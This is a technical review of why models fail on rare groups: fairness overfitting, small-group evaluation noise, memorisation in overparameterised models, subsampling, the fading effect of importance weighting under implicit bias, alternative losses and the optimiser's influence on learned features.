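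Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, study demographic parity, which requires a model to give two groups the same average prediction. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the difference between the groups was larger at test than in training, especially with little training data. This held for ERM and for three fairness penalties, one of which sometimes doubled the gap. They also prove an upper bound on the expected gap for n training examples, of which n₀ and n₁ belong to the two groups:

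gap ≤ √( (n/2) · E[(1/(n₀+2) + 1/(n₁+2))²] · I )

The quantity I measures how much the trained parameters reveal about the training inputs and their group labels. For 1,000 examples and a fixed I, the bound is about 21 times as large with groups of 10 and 990 as with two groups of 500. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) likewise concludes that parity carries over to new data only if the model's dependence on its sample is limited and neither group is extremely small.

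Laakom and colleagues then filled each training batch with equal numbers of men and women. For one penalty, this lowered the test difference between the groups from 0.101 to 0.059 with 250 training examples, and from 0.098 to 0.008 with 2,500. The drop was larger with 2,500 examples, where overfitting should matter less, which suggests that balanced batches help mainly by making the penalty work better in training.

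### Noise in small test groups

If a model is right on a share p of n random test examples from a group, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(p(1−p)/n). This error shrinks as n grows, so Sagawa and colleagues enlarged the rare groups at test where they could. They placed equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and water, then weighted the groups by their training proportions when computing average accuracy. For MultiNLI, they moved half of the examples into the validation and test sets.

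They could not create more photographs of blond men for CelebA, and the test group has only about 180, judging by their standard errors. Sampling error in the worst-group accuracy of 41.1% is therefore about seven points either way, far too little to explain a gap of 59 points. But it could explain the gain of 1.1 points from the group adjustment, which is a difference of about two photographs.

The usual error formula fails for very small groups. If a model is right on all ten examples, p(1−p) is zero, so the formula gives an uncertainty of zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that this can produce false findings of unfairness. In simulations in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value 91.4% of the time for groups of 10 and 95.6% of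 the time for groups of 200.

The software package *meval* (2025) uses the Wilson interval for accuracy instead. When a model is right on all n examples, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is n/(n + 3.84), which is 72% for ten examples and 34% for two. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images per rare group, so a model could get both right and still fail on most new images from that group. This made it hard for them to choose between versions of a model.

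Picking out the worst group also biases its measured accuracy downward. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of four groups, and each group has 25 test examples. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 84%. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) reduces the noise in these measurements by combining each group's measured accuracy with a prediction based on other groups. This makes most estimates more precise, but it could hide a real collapse in a small group that the prediction misses.

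Standard errors of this kind also don't account for variation across training runs or set-ups. After tuning the ℓ2 penalty and the stopping time, Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group test accuracy of 47.8% for ERM on CelebA, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Kulynych and colleagues tuned the same two settings and obtained 73.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points over three random splits of the data.

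## Why does a network that fits every minority example fail on new ones?

In the group DRO study, networks trained with ERM fitted almost every minority example but failed on many new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that such networks memorise their minority examples. On Waterbirds, the network labels most images by their background. It fits the exceptions using accidental details that new images don't share, perhaps an odd shadow or the position of a branch.

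### Larger models do worse on the minority

Sagawa and colleagues trained models of different sizes with a reweighted loss, which divides the loss of each example by its group's share p_g of the training set:

L_rw(θ) = average over training examples of ℓ(θ; x, y)/p_g

Every group then has the same total weight. On CelebA, the weight of a blond man is about 117, against 1 in ERM.

The CelebA model was a ten-layer image network whose width was increased from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds model was a linear classifier trained on m random combinations of the features that a fixed pretrained network computed from each image, with any negative combinations set to zero. The experiments varied m from 1 to 10,000.

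| Model | Worst-group error, training | Worst-group error, test |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide enough to interpolate | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, enough features to interpolate | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error improved with size on both datasets, so a developer who looked only at the average would choose the large models.

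With ERM, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Small models therefore do well on the minority only if the loss gives minority examples enough weight. A small model can't fit these examples one by one, so it can only lower their loss by finding a pattern that also works for them. A large model could also reach zero training error by using the same pattern and memorising the few examples that don't fit it. The question is why training doesn't lead to that solution.

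### Two conditions on the data

Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 training examples to find out when increasing model size hurts. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a. Both are −1 or 1, and a equals y in 90% of examples. The input has 100 core features, each equal to y plus noise of variance 100, and 100 spurious features, each equal to a plus noise of variance 1.

A small model had the lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at around 55%. A large model did best when noise centred on zero replaced the spurious features.

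They then varied two quantities. One was the majority share, p_maj, which is the share of examples in which a equals y. The other was the spurious-core information ratio:

r = σ²_core / σ²_spu

Here σ²_core and σ²_spu are the variances of the noise in the core and spurious features, so a high r means that the spurious features indicate the attribute a more clearly than the core features indicate the label y. Increasing model size hurt performance on the worst group only when both p_maj and r were high enough. With p_maj at 0.5, large models beat every small one, and small models did better only when r was at least 1.

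Sagawa and colleagues hypothesise that training tends towards the solution that requires memorising fewer examples. A model that relies on the spurious features must memorise the minority examples, while one that relies on the core features must memorise every example, in any group, whose core features are too noisy to give the right label.

### Memorising in a linear model

They made this precise with a simpler model, in which the input has one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features:

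x_core ~ N(y, σ²_core),  x_spu ~ N(a, σ²_spu),  x_noise ~ N(0, (σ²_noise/N)·I)

The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where w is the weight vector. Each example's noise vector has a squared length of about σ²_noise. When N is very large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. Adding α_i times example i's noise vector to w therefore changes w·x by about α_i σ²_noise for that example and hardly changes it for any other, whether in the training set or new. Sagawa and colleagues say the model memorises example i if the size of α_i exceeds a fixed threshold.

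With many more noise features than examples, many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. If one trains with an ℓ2 penalty and shrinks the penalty towards zero, the direction of w approaches that of the minimum-norm separator, with or without group weights (the next section explains why the weights drop out). This is the solution of

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i (w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

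The squared norm is approximately

‖w‖² ≈ w²_core + w²_spu + σ²_noise · (α₁² + … + α_n²)

so every memorised example adds to it. A preference for a small norm is then, roughly, a preference for memorising little.

If training favours models that memorise fewer examples, it can favour the spurious feature. For example, a training set might have 1,000 examples, a core feature with a noise variance of 1 and a spurious feature without noise. The core feature has the wrong sign when its noise exceeds one standard deviation in the wrong direction. This has a probability of 15.9%, so a model that relies on the core feature must memorise about 159 examples. A model that relies on the spurious feature must memorise only the minority examples, so it memorises fewer whenever the minority has fewer than about 159 examples.

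This count simplifies the comparison of norms, because the norm depends on the size of each α_i. An example on the right side of the boundary but too close to it also needs a small α_i. With a weight u on the spurious feature, each majority example needs α_i of size (1 − u)/σ²_noise and each minority example needs (1 + u)/σ²_noise. If σ²_noise is small compared with the number of examples n, and q is the minority's share, the squared norm is smallest at u = 1 − 2q, where it is about 4q(1 − q) · n/σ²_noise. With the core feature alone, the smallest squared norm is about 0.46 · n/σ²_noise. The two are equal when the minority is about 133 in 1,000 examples, rather than 159. The minimum-norm separator can also combine both features, so its reliance on the spurious one changes gradually as the minority grows.

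Sagawa and colleagues prove two general bounds of this kind, which hold with high probability when the core feature is noisy, the spurious feature is nearly noise-free and N is large enough. Their Proposition 1 covers separators that ignore the core feature, and at least one of these satisfies

‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ · n_min/σ²_noise

where n_min is the number of minority examples and each γ is a constant. To prove it, they set the spurious weight to about 1.3, which fits all majority examples without memorising, and give every minority example the same α_i in size. Proposition 2 covers separators that ignore the spurious feature, and all of these satisfy

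‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ · n/σ²_noise

because the core feature fails on a constant fraction of the whole training set. The first bound grows with the minority and the second with the whole training set, so if the minority is a small enough share of the data, relying on the spurious feature gives the smaller norm.

Theorem 1 extends the argument to separators that use both features. The minimum-norm separator can't have a larger norm than the one constructed for Proposition 1, so it memorises at most 0.5% of the majority examples. It needs a large weight on the spurious feature to fit nearly all the others, because their core features are noisy. On a new minority example, that weight pushes the output towards the wrong label.

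By the theorem, with enough noise features, worst-group test error is at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. With no noise features and unlimited examples, reweighted logistic regression has a worst-group error below 1/4 on the same kind of data. Its weight on the spurious feature tends to zero, so the only remaining errors come from noise in the core feature.

The theorem's conditions are extreme. The minority can be at most one example in 2,001 and must have at least 100 members, so the training set needs about 200,000 examples. In CelebA, blond men are 17 times as common as this limit allows. The theorem proves that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't predict how much harm to expect on a real dataset. The simulation, with a minority of 10%, is better evidence that the harm can also occur under less extreme conditions.

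### Is the number of memorised examples what matters?

Sagawa and colleagues point out that their model favours the spurious feature because it is less noisy, whereas in practice the core feature might be just as reliable but harder to learn. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this. The core feature matches the label perfectly, so a model that used it wouldn't have to memorise anything, but gradient descent learns the spurious feature faster because it has a larger scale.

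The outcome depends on whether the inputs contain noise specific to each example. Without such noise, the model first learns the spurious feature, which fits the majority. It can then fit the minority only by shifting to the core feature, and it ends up accurate on every group. With such noise, the model memorises the minority instead, and its training loss reaches zero, so training no longer pushes it towards the core feature. Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. They show that as the training set grows, test accuracy approaches 100% in the first case, while in the second the classifier predicts the spurious attribute on nearly every new input, even if the majority makes up only slightly more than half of the data.

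This supports the claim that memorising causes the failure, but not the claim that training minimises the number of memorised examples. A model that used the core feature wouldn't need to memorise any examples here, yet the model doesn't learn that feature. The order of learning and the scale of the features also matter.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* analyses the order of learning in a simplified model of a wide network. If α is the majority share and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, the spurious feature dominates early in training when

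β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

During this period the average model gives majority examples the right label and minority examples the wrong one. With a majority share of 95%, the spurious feature needs to be only 1.1 times as strong as the core feature, with 75% it needs to be twice as strong, and with 50% the condition can't hold. These are much the same two conditions as in the simulations of Sagawa and colleagues, though the result covers only the start of training. As the noise-free case of Bayat and colleagues shows, a model can begin with the spurious feature and still end with the core feature if it can't memorise. (A later section discusses why networks tend to learn simple features first.)

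There is also direct evidence that real networks memorise. An example's self-influence is how much the probability the network gives its label falls when that example is left out of training. Bayat and colleagues estimated self-influence for a network trained on Waterbirds with ERM, and found it higher in the minority groups than in the majority groups. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced the effect to a small set of neurons. Interfering with these neurons greatly reduced training accuracy on minority examples but hardly changed it on majority examples.

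Memorising does harm when it replaces learning the core feature, but it isn't always harmful. In a regression task with noisy targets, Bayat and colleagues found that a model could learn the true function and use example-specific noise only to fit the remaining errors, with little effect on new inputs.

### A different explanation from regression

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) reach a similar conclusion about large models without counting memorised examples. They study ERM with squared loss. To measure how much a model relies on the spurious feature, they replace the core part of an input with that of an unrelated input, for example replacing a boat with a truck but keeping the blue background. They then compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label, which is zero if the model ignores the background.

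For linear regression with more examples than input dimensions and no penalty, this covariance is zero on average. An ℓ2 penalty makes it positive, and at first it grows with the strength of the penalty. This happens because the penalty is smaller when weight is spread over correlated features. For example, splitting a weight of 1 equally between two identical features halves the sum of squares.

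Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide model with random features, like the one used for Waterbirds, gives almost the same outputs as linear regression with a penalty. This effective penalty is positive even when the developer sets none, and its size depends on the model's non-linear function. With no explicit penalty, the model relied on the spurious feature when it used the common tanh function, but hardly did when the function was nearly linear.

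In this analysis, too, large models rely on spurious features that a small model would ignore. But this reliance is partly useful, because a blue background helps a model recognise boats as long as boats in new photographs also tend to have one. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data, the penalty with the lowest average test loss lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still increases with the penalty. Large models may therefore fail on the minority partly because relying on spurious features lowers average error, and not only because they overfit.

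Two of their results seem to conflict with those of Sagawa and colleagues. The first is that small models trained with ERM learn no spurious correlation, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' small models did badly on the worst group in CelebA and Waterbirds. The difference probably comes from the data. In the regression model, the spurious feature adds no information about the label beyond what the core feature provides. In Sagawa and colleagues' model, the core feature is a noisy sign of the label, so the spurious feature adds information and even a small model benefits from using it. Real photographs are probably closer to the second case, since a bird may be blurred or half hidden.

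The second apparent conflict is about regularisation. It increases reliance on the spurious feature in the regression analysis, but it improved worst-group performance in Sagawa and colleagues' large models. That improvement appeared only with the reweighted loss. With ERM, strong regularisation left worst-group error as high as before or raised it. The regression analysis covers ERM but not the reweighted loss.

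Changing the preference for a small norm while keeping interpolation is not always enough. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove that, in a simple setting, any training method that interpolates, even with an arbitrarily small margin, fails to produce a classifier that is invariant in the way robustness or fairness requires. Their own non-interpolating method succeeds in the same setting, so the failure there comes from fitting every example, whichever solution training selects.

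### Why discarding majority examples helps

If relying on the core feature requires more memorisation because the majority is so large, removing part of the majority should help. Subsampling means randomly discarding examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest, then training with ERM on the rest. Subsampling the 1,000 examples above, 50 of which are in the minority, leaves 50 majority and 50 minority examples. A network that relies on the spurious feature must still memorise 50 examples, but one that relies on the core feature now has to memorise only about 16.

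Sagawa and colleagues found that subsampling reversed the effect of model size, so that larger models did better both on the worst group and on average. On CelebA, a large model trained on subsampled data had a worst-group test error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data with the reweighted loss.

The method wastes most of the training data. It uses 3.4% of the CelebA training set, discarding more than 157,000 photographs, and keeps only 224 images from Waterbirds. Its average test error on CelebA was 11.1%, about the same as the small reweighted model's but more than twice the best ERM model's 4.6%.

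Standard learning theory doesn't explain why discarding data helps. Its basic bounds concern the worst classifier that fits the training set, and removing examples only enlarges the set of classifiers that fit. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, offer a geometric explanation that doesn't depend on memorising. A maximum-margin classifier puts its boundary midway between the closest examples of the two classes, and a larger sample usually extends further from its mean. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. With a single feature and classes of these sizes, the boundary shifts by about 0.7 standard deviations towards the smaller class. Equal sample sizes remove the shift. Unequal groups within balanced classes tilt the boundary in a similar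 way.

Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling makes no difference when the data have a uniform distribution, because this distribution has no tails and the extremes hardly move as the sample grows. Their explanation and the memorisation account both apply to maximum-margin classifiers and predict the gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, so we can't use those gains to choose between them.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* more recently compared networks trained on all the data with networks trained on 10% subsets, weighting classes equally in both cases. MetaShift and UrbanCars are two other image collections with spurious correlations. The table gives worst-group test accuracies.

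| Training data | Waterbirds | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 81.2% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| 10%, balanced with group labels | 92.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| 10%, selected without group labels | 91.9% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Using less data is harmful in itself, as the random subsets show, so the gain comes from changing the proportions of the groups. On MetaShift, balancing with group labels didn't help, and the three-point drop is within the variation between runs. The best subset there came from a method that trains a deliberately biased network, then looks for examples where that network has a high loss, so the choice of examples within each group evidently matters too.

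### Pretrained networks

The theorem concerns linear models, and the CelebA experiment used a small network, but developers more often start from a large pretrained network. Pretraining doesn't prevent the failure. The networks in the group DRO study were pretrained, and the Waterbirds experiment on model size used features from a pretrained network.

A larger pretrained network may still do better. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained image and language networks of many sizes with ERM until they fitted the training data. Increasing the size didn't raise worst-group error in any setting. For pretrained networks, it reduced the error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but made little difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer network had about 18% less worst-group error than an 18-layer one. Networks trained from random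 weights did not improve with size.

These results don't contradict Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that size did no harm with ERM. The improvement in pretrained networks may fit the memorisation account, if larger pretrained networks extract the core feature with less noise. In the example with 1,000 training examples, halving the standard deviation of the core noise reduces the number whose core feature has the wrong sign from 159 to about 23. A network relying on the core feature would then have fewer examples to memorise than one relying on the spurious feature, which would have to memorise the minority of 50. Pham and colleagues leave the effect of pretraining to future work, so this explanation is still a guess. Fine-tuning pretrained networks of different sizes with the reweighted loss would test it directly, but neither study did this.

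## Why does giving rare groups more weight stop working?

The reweighted loss of the last section improved small models' performance on the minority, but it didn't help models large enough to interpolate the training data. It uses importance weighting, which dates from the 1950s. Statisticians use this technique to estimate an average over one distribution, q, from data drawn from another, p. If they multiply each example's loss by q(x)/p(x), the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the average loss under q.

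Weights matter most when a model can't fit all its data. Suppose a model can't tell 100 training photographs apart, 95 of landbirds and 5 of waterbirds, so it must give them all the same probability of showing a waterbird. Cross-entropy is lowest when that probability is 5%. If each waterbird counts 19 times, it is lowest at 50%, and at any higher weight the model labels all 100 photographs "waterbird". A model that can fit every example doesn't have to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on the other. As with group DRO, the weights can then affect the model only by changing which of the many possible solutions training reaches.

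### An effect that fades

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They tried 17 weightings, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs depended strongly on the weights. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training.

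The differently weighted networks also tended to agree on individual images. Each weighting's label for an image was the majority vote of its nine runs, and on the average test image, 82% of the weightings agreed. Within a single weighting, 78% of the nine runs agreed on average. Voting removes some random variation, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that changing the weighting affected the labels little more than changing the random starting point did.

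When every photograph is labeled correctly, the best classifier is the same whatever the weights, so Byrd and Lipton also ran a test with 5% of the training labels in each class flipped. A photograph of a cat then has the label "dog" 5% of the time, and giving dogs more than 19 times as much weight as cats makes "dog" the best answer even for cats. The network could still fit all its training labels, and the weights again had little effect.

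The effect of the weights fades slowly. The shares of cats and dogs began to converge only long after the network reached perfect training accuracy. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise sentences with the same meaning, the more extreme weightings took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers usually stop after three or four, so the weights may still have an effect in ordinary fine-tuning.

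An ℓ2 penalty restored part of the effect, but dropout, which sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero at each step, did not. Weighting still affected a residual network after 1,000 passes, but only if the network used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside it. The reason is unclear. When one class was rarer in training, weighting failed to balance the predictions, though subsampling did change them.

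In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with three runs per setting. By about the 230th pass through the training data, networks trained with importance weights from 128:1 to 1:128 all labelled about half of the test images as dogs. The ℓ2 penalty again restored some of the weights' effect and dropout did not, but the penalty made no difference when the training data were imbalanced.

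Vo also used two crescents of points that no straight line can separate. At the end of training, the weights still affected logistic regression, which can only draw a straight line, but not a small network that could separate the crescents. When one crescent had ten times as many points as the other, however, weighting helped the network too, perhaps because the network was still far from its final solution.

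### Why the weights drop out

The explanation comes from linear classifiers, which predict the sign of w·x. The classifier is right on example i when w·z_i is positive, where z_i = y_i x_i. The data are separable if some w classifies every example correctly. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−u)) with u = w·z_i, and for large u it is almost exactly e^(−u). Doubling a w that separates the data always lowers this loss, so the loss has no minimum and w keeps growing, although only its direction affects the predictions.

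Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that under gradient descent with a small enough learning rate

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the minimum-norm separator from the last section. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the direction of w tends to that of ŵ. This direction also maximizes the margin, which means it puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. An algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach one particular solution among many that fit equally well.

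The weights drop out because of the exponential. An example with weight a contributes

a · e^(−w·z) = e^(−(w·z − log a))

to the loss, so the weight acts like a fixed shift of log a in w·z. A weight of 10 is a shift of 2.3, and even the weight of 117 on blond men in CelebA is a shift of only 4.8. As w grows, w·z grows without limit and a fixed shift becomes negligible. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, put it another way: a weight of 10 is equivalent to ten copies of the example, and copies don't move the maximum-margin boundary.

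A small example shows how slowly this happens. Take two training examples, z₁ and z₂, of length 1 and at right angles to each other, with weights 10 and 1. Let w₁ and w₂ be the components of w along them, both starting at zero. With the exponential loss and very small steps (gradient flow), they follow

dw₁/dt = 10e^(−w₁),  dw₂/dt = e^(−w₂)

and the solutions are w₁ = log(1 + 10t) and w₂ = log(1 + t).

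| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.69 | 1.70 | 3.46 |
| 100 | 6.91 | 4.62 | 2.29 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 11.51 | 9.21 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.12 | 13.82 | 2.30 | 1.17 |

The difference settles at log 10, while the ratio tends to 1, its value in the maximum-margin direction. The ratio reaches 1.01 only when t is about 10¹⁰⁰, but predictions can change much sooner. A new input with component 1 along z₁ and −2 along z₂ gets a positive score only while the ratio is above 2, which is before t = 8. Weights can therefore stop affecting predictions on many inputs long before training gets close to the limit.

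The general theorem has the same slow rate. The distance from the maximum-margin direction falls only like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

An ℓ2 penalty stops w from growing. If we add λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss in the example, the ratio at the minimum is 2.16 for λ = 0.1, 1.42 for λ = 0.001 and 1.20 for λ = 0.000001. This explains why a penalty restores part of the effect and why the weights drop out as the penalty shrinks to zero. Dropout doesn't penalise large parameters, so it doesn't help. The real influence of a weight then depends on λ as well, and Byrd and Lipton ask how a developer is supposed to choose a penalty that gives the intended weighting. (A later section discusses weighting under private training.)

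*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves a similar result for networks in which scaling all parameters by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. As the ℓ2 penalty goes to zero, the solution with the lowest penalised loss approaches the largest possible margin, whatever bounded positive weights the training examples are given. The result assumes that the network separates the training data, and it excludes networks with common components such as bias terms.

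### Weights that change during training

Group DRO changes its weights at every step, so an argument for fixed weights doesn't cover it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the argument to any method that takes gradient steps on

q₁(t) · ℓ₁ + … + q_N(t) · ℓ_N

where ℓ_i is the loss of example i and the weights q_i(t) sum to one but may change with t. They call this class generalised reweighting.

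In a linear model with squared loss, the gradient of example i's loss is a multiple of its input x_i. So however the examples are weighted, training can only move the parameters from their starting point by a linear combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the data. Every weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at the same parameters as ERM.

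The training loss is guaranteed to reach zero if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight settles at a positive value. Under these conditions, Zhai and colleagues prove that very wide networks trained with squared loss also end up with almost the same outputs as under ERM. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, weighted training and ERM both converge to the maximum-margin direction. With an ℓ2 penalty and squared loss, a wide network whose training loss falls below ε differs from the ERM network by at most about √ε. The penalty therefore makes a real difference only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data.

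The theory doesn't cover wide networks trained with cross-entropy and no penalty, which is an important case. The proof for wide networks treats them as nearly linear around their starting parameters, and this approximation fails when the parameters grow without limit. It is also not obvious that group DRO's weights settle at positive values, so Zhai and colleagues checked this with a linear model trained on six images of digits.

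Results from real networks are mixed. In the original group DRO study, group DRO with standard regularisation did no better than ERM on CelebA, as the theory predicts, but clearly better on Waterbirds. Wang and colleagues trained networks on 2% of CelebA until the networks interpolated the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 60.4% with group DRO and 43.1% with ERM. The theory describes the end of very long training, and these networks may have been far from that point.

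### What weights do before the limit

Weights can also change how fast training approaches the limit. For separable data and a linear model, Xu and colleagues bound the distance from the maximum-margin direction by a constant times

[log N + KL(p* ‖ a) + M] / (γ* log t)

γ* is the largest possible margin. The list a contains the weights, rescaled to sum to one, and M limits how extreme the weights can be. The list p* gives each example's share in determining the maximum-margin solution, which is zero for examples far from the boundary. KL measures how much a and p* differ, so the bound is smaller when examples near the boundary get more weight. In the example above, p* is (½, ½), and equal weights would give the maximum-margin direction from the start.

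Reaching the maximum-margin solution sooner may not help a rare group, because that solution may rely on the spurious feature. Stopping early may be better, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain what weighting does early in training in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights, it had learned all of these distinctions by about step 70.

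In a simplified model of a network, the speed of learning a distinction between classes is proportional to a measure of how strongly that distinction appears in the training labels. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, this measure is about √R times as large for two common classes as for two rare ones. With R = 10, the network learns the common distinction about three times as fast. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the speeds roughly equal, but they don't change the end point of training.

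Weights keep their effect to the end when the data aren't separable. This often happens when a developer retrains only the last layer of a network. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, find the best weight for a rare class with share π of the data, for squared loss and bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes. If δ is the number of parameters per example and r = (1 − π)/π is the usual weight, it is

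r + (r − 1) · δ/(2π − δ)

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 and the best weight is 7. As δ approaches 2π, the best weight grows without limit, and beyond that point no weight can make the two classes' errors equal. So weighting becomes less effective as the model gets larger relative to its data, even before the data are separable. The best weight also gives lower error than subsampling in this setting, because subsampling leaves fewer examples per parameter.

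### Losses with a different limit

Wang and colleagues argue that the cause of the problem is the exponential tail of the loss, and not overparameterisation. They replace it with a loss that falls like 1/u^α for large u. If w doubles, every such term shrinks by the same factor, 2^α, so the weights keep their relative influence. Gradient descent on a linear model then tends to the direction that minimises

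a₁/(w·z₁)^α + … + a_N/(w·z_N)^α

among vectors w of length 1 that classify every training example correctly. In the two-example case, the ratio w₁/w₂ now tends to 10^(1/(α + 2)), which is 2.15 for α = 1.

With α = 1, a weight thus acts only through its cube root. This fits a theorem by Wang and colleagues for two classes in high dimensions, where one class has τ times as many training examples as the other. If the rare class gets weights of about τ³ instead of the usual τ, the error on a balanced test set can approach zero in cases where the maximum-margin classifier's error stays above 12.5%.

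They also trained networks to interpolate the training data, using the small CelebA sample and a version of CIFAR-10 with ten times as many cats as dogs. The table gives average accuracy on balanced test sets. "Stronger weights" are the usual weights squared on CelebA and raised to the power 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and loss | No weights | Usual weights | Stronger weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, cross-entropy | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.7% |
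| CelebA, polynomial tail | 78.5% | 80.7% | 82.7% |
| Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.4% |
| Cats and dogs, polynomial tail | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% |

The weights work as intended only when the loss has a polynomial tail, and even then the gains are modest. On the worst CelebA group, a tuned polynomial loss reached 53.3% accuracy, compared with 43.1% for weighted cross-entropy and 72.1% for subsampling. The subsampling result varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of 8.6 points. Weighted cross-entropy with early stopping reached 84.9% on CelebA, more than either loss reached after interpolation.

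Another approach gives rare groups larger margins. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, study the loss

a · log(1 + e^ι · e^(−Δu))

where a, ι and Δ can differ between classes or groups. The weight a and the additive term ι only shift u by a fixed amount, so they drop out in the limit. The factor Δ rescales u, and a group with half the Δ ends up with twice the margin.

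This factor can do harm early in training. In the two-example case with both weights equal to 1 and Δ = ½ for the first example, w₁ = 2 log(1 + t/4), and the ratio w₁/w₂ tends to 2. But at t = 1 the ratio is only 0.64, because the smaller Δ also shrinks the first example's gradient, and it doesn't pass 1 until t = 8. Kini and colleagues therefore use ι to help the rare group early in training, while Δ determines the limit.

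On Waterbirds, their networks had a worst-group accuracy of 68.1% with ordinary cross-entropy, 70.1% with the additive term, 75.4% with the factor and 76.7% with both. Group DRO reached 75.2% alone and 79.9% with the factor. The 79.9% is still about five points below Sagawa and colleagues' result for group DRO with a strong ℓ2 penalty, although the two studies' ERM baselines differ by eight points. A better loss may not be enough if the model still interpolates the training data, since Wald and colleagues proved that every interpolating method fails in the setting they studied, whatever loss it uses.

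## Does the choice of optimiser change which features are learned?

Soudry and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained with gradient descent tends to the minimum-norm separator, but this result does not hold for every optimiser. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that Adam tends to a separator that keeps the largest single weight as small as possible. In this comparison, SGD has its narrow sense of the plain gradient step without Adam's rescaling.

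Suppose a spurious feature and a core feature both match the label in every training example, but the spurious feature has twice the scale, so that y·x = (2, 1). Gradient descent gives the spurious feature twice the weight of the core feature, while Adam gives them equal weight. If the two features disagree on a new input, the spurious feature contributes four times as much to the output as the core feature under gradient descent, and twice as much under Adam. The optimiser changes how much the model relies on each feature, but both models still get this input wrong.

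### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. Researchers often use it to explain why networks generalise well, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) show in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also make a network ignore useful features. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A linear feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one piece is enough. In a 5-slab feature, the two classes alternate over five intervals, so the boundary needs four pieces.

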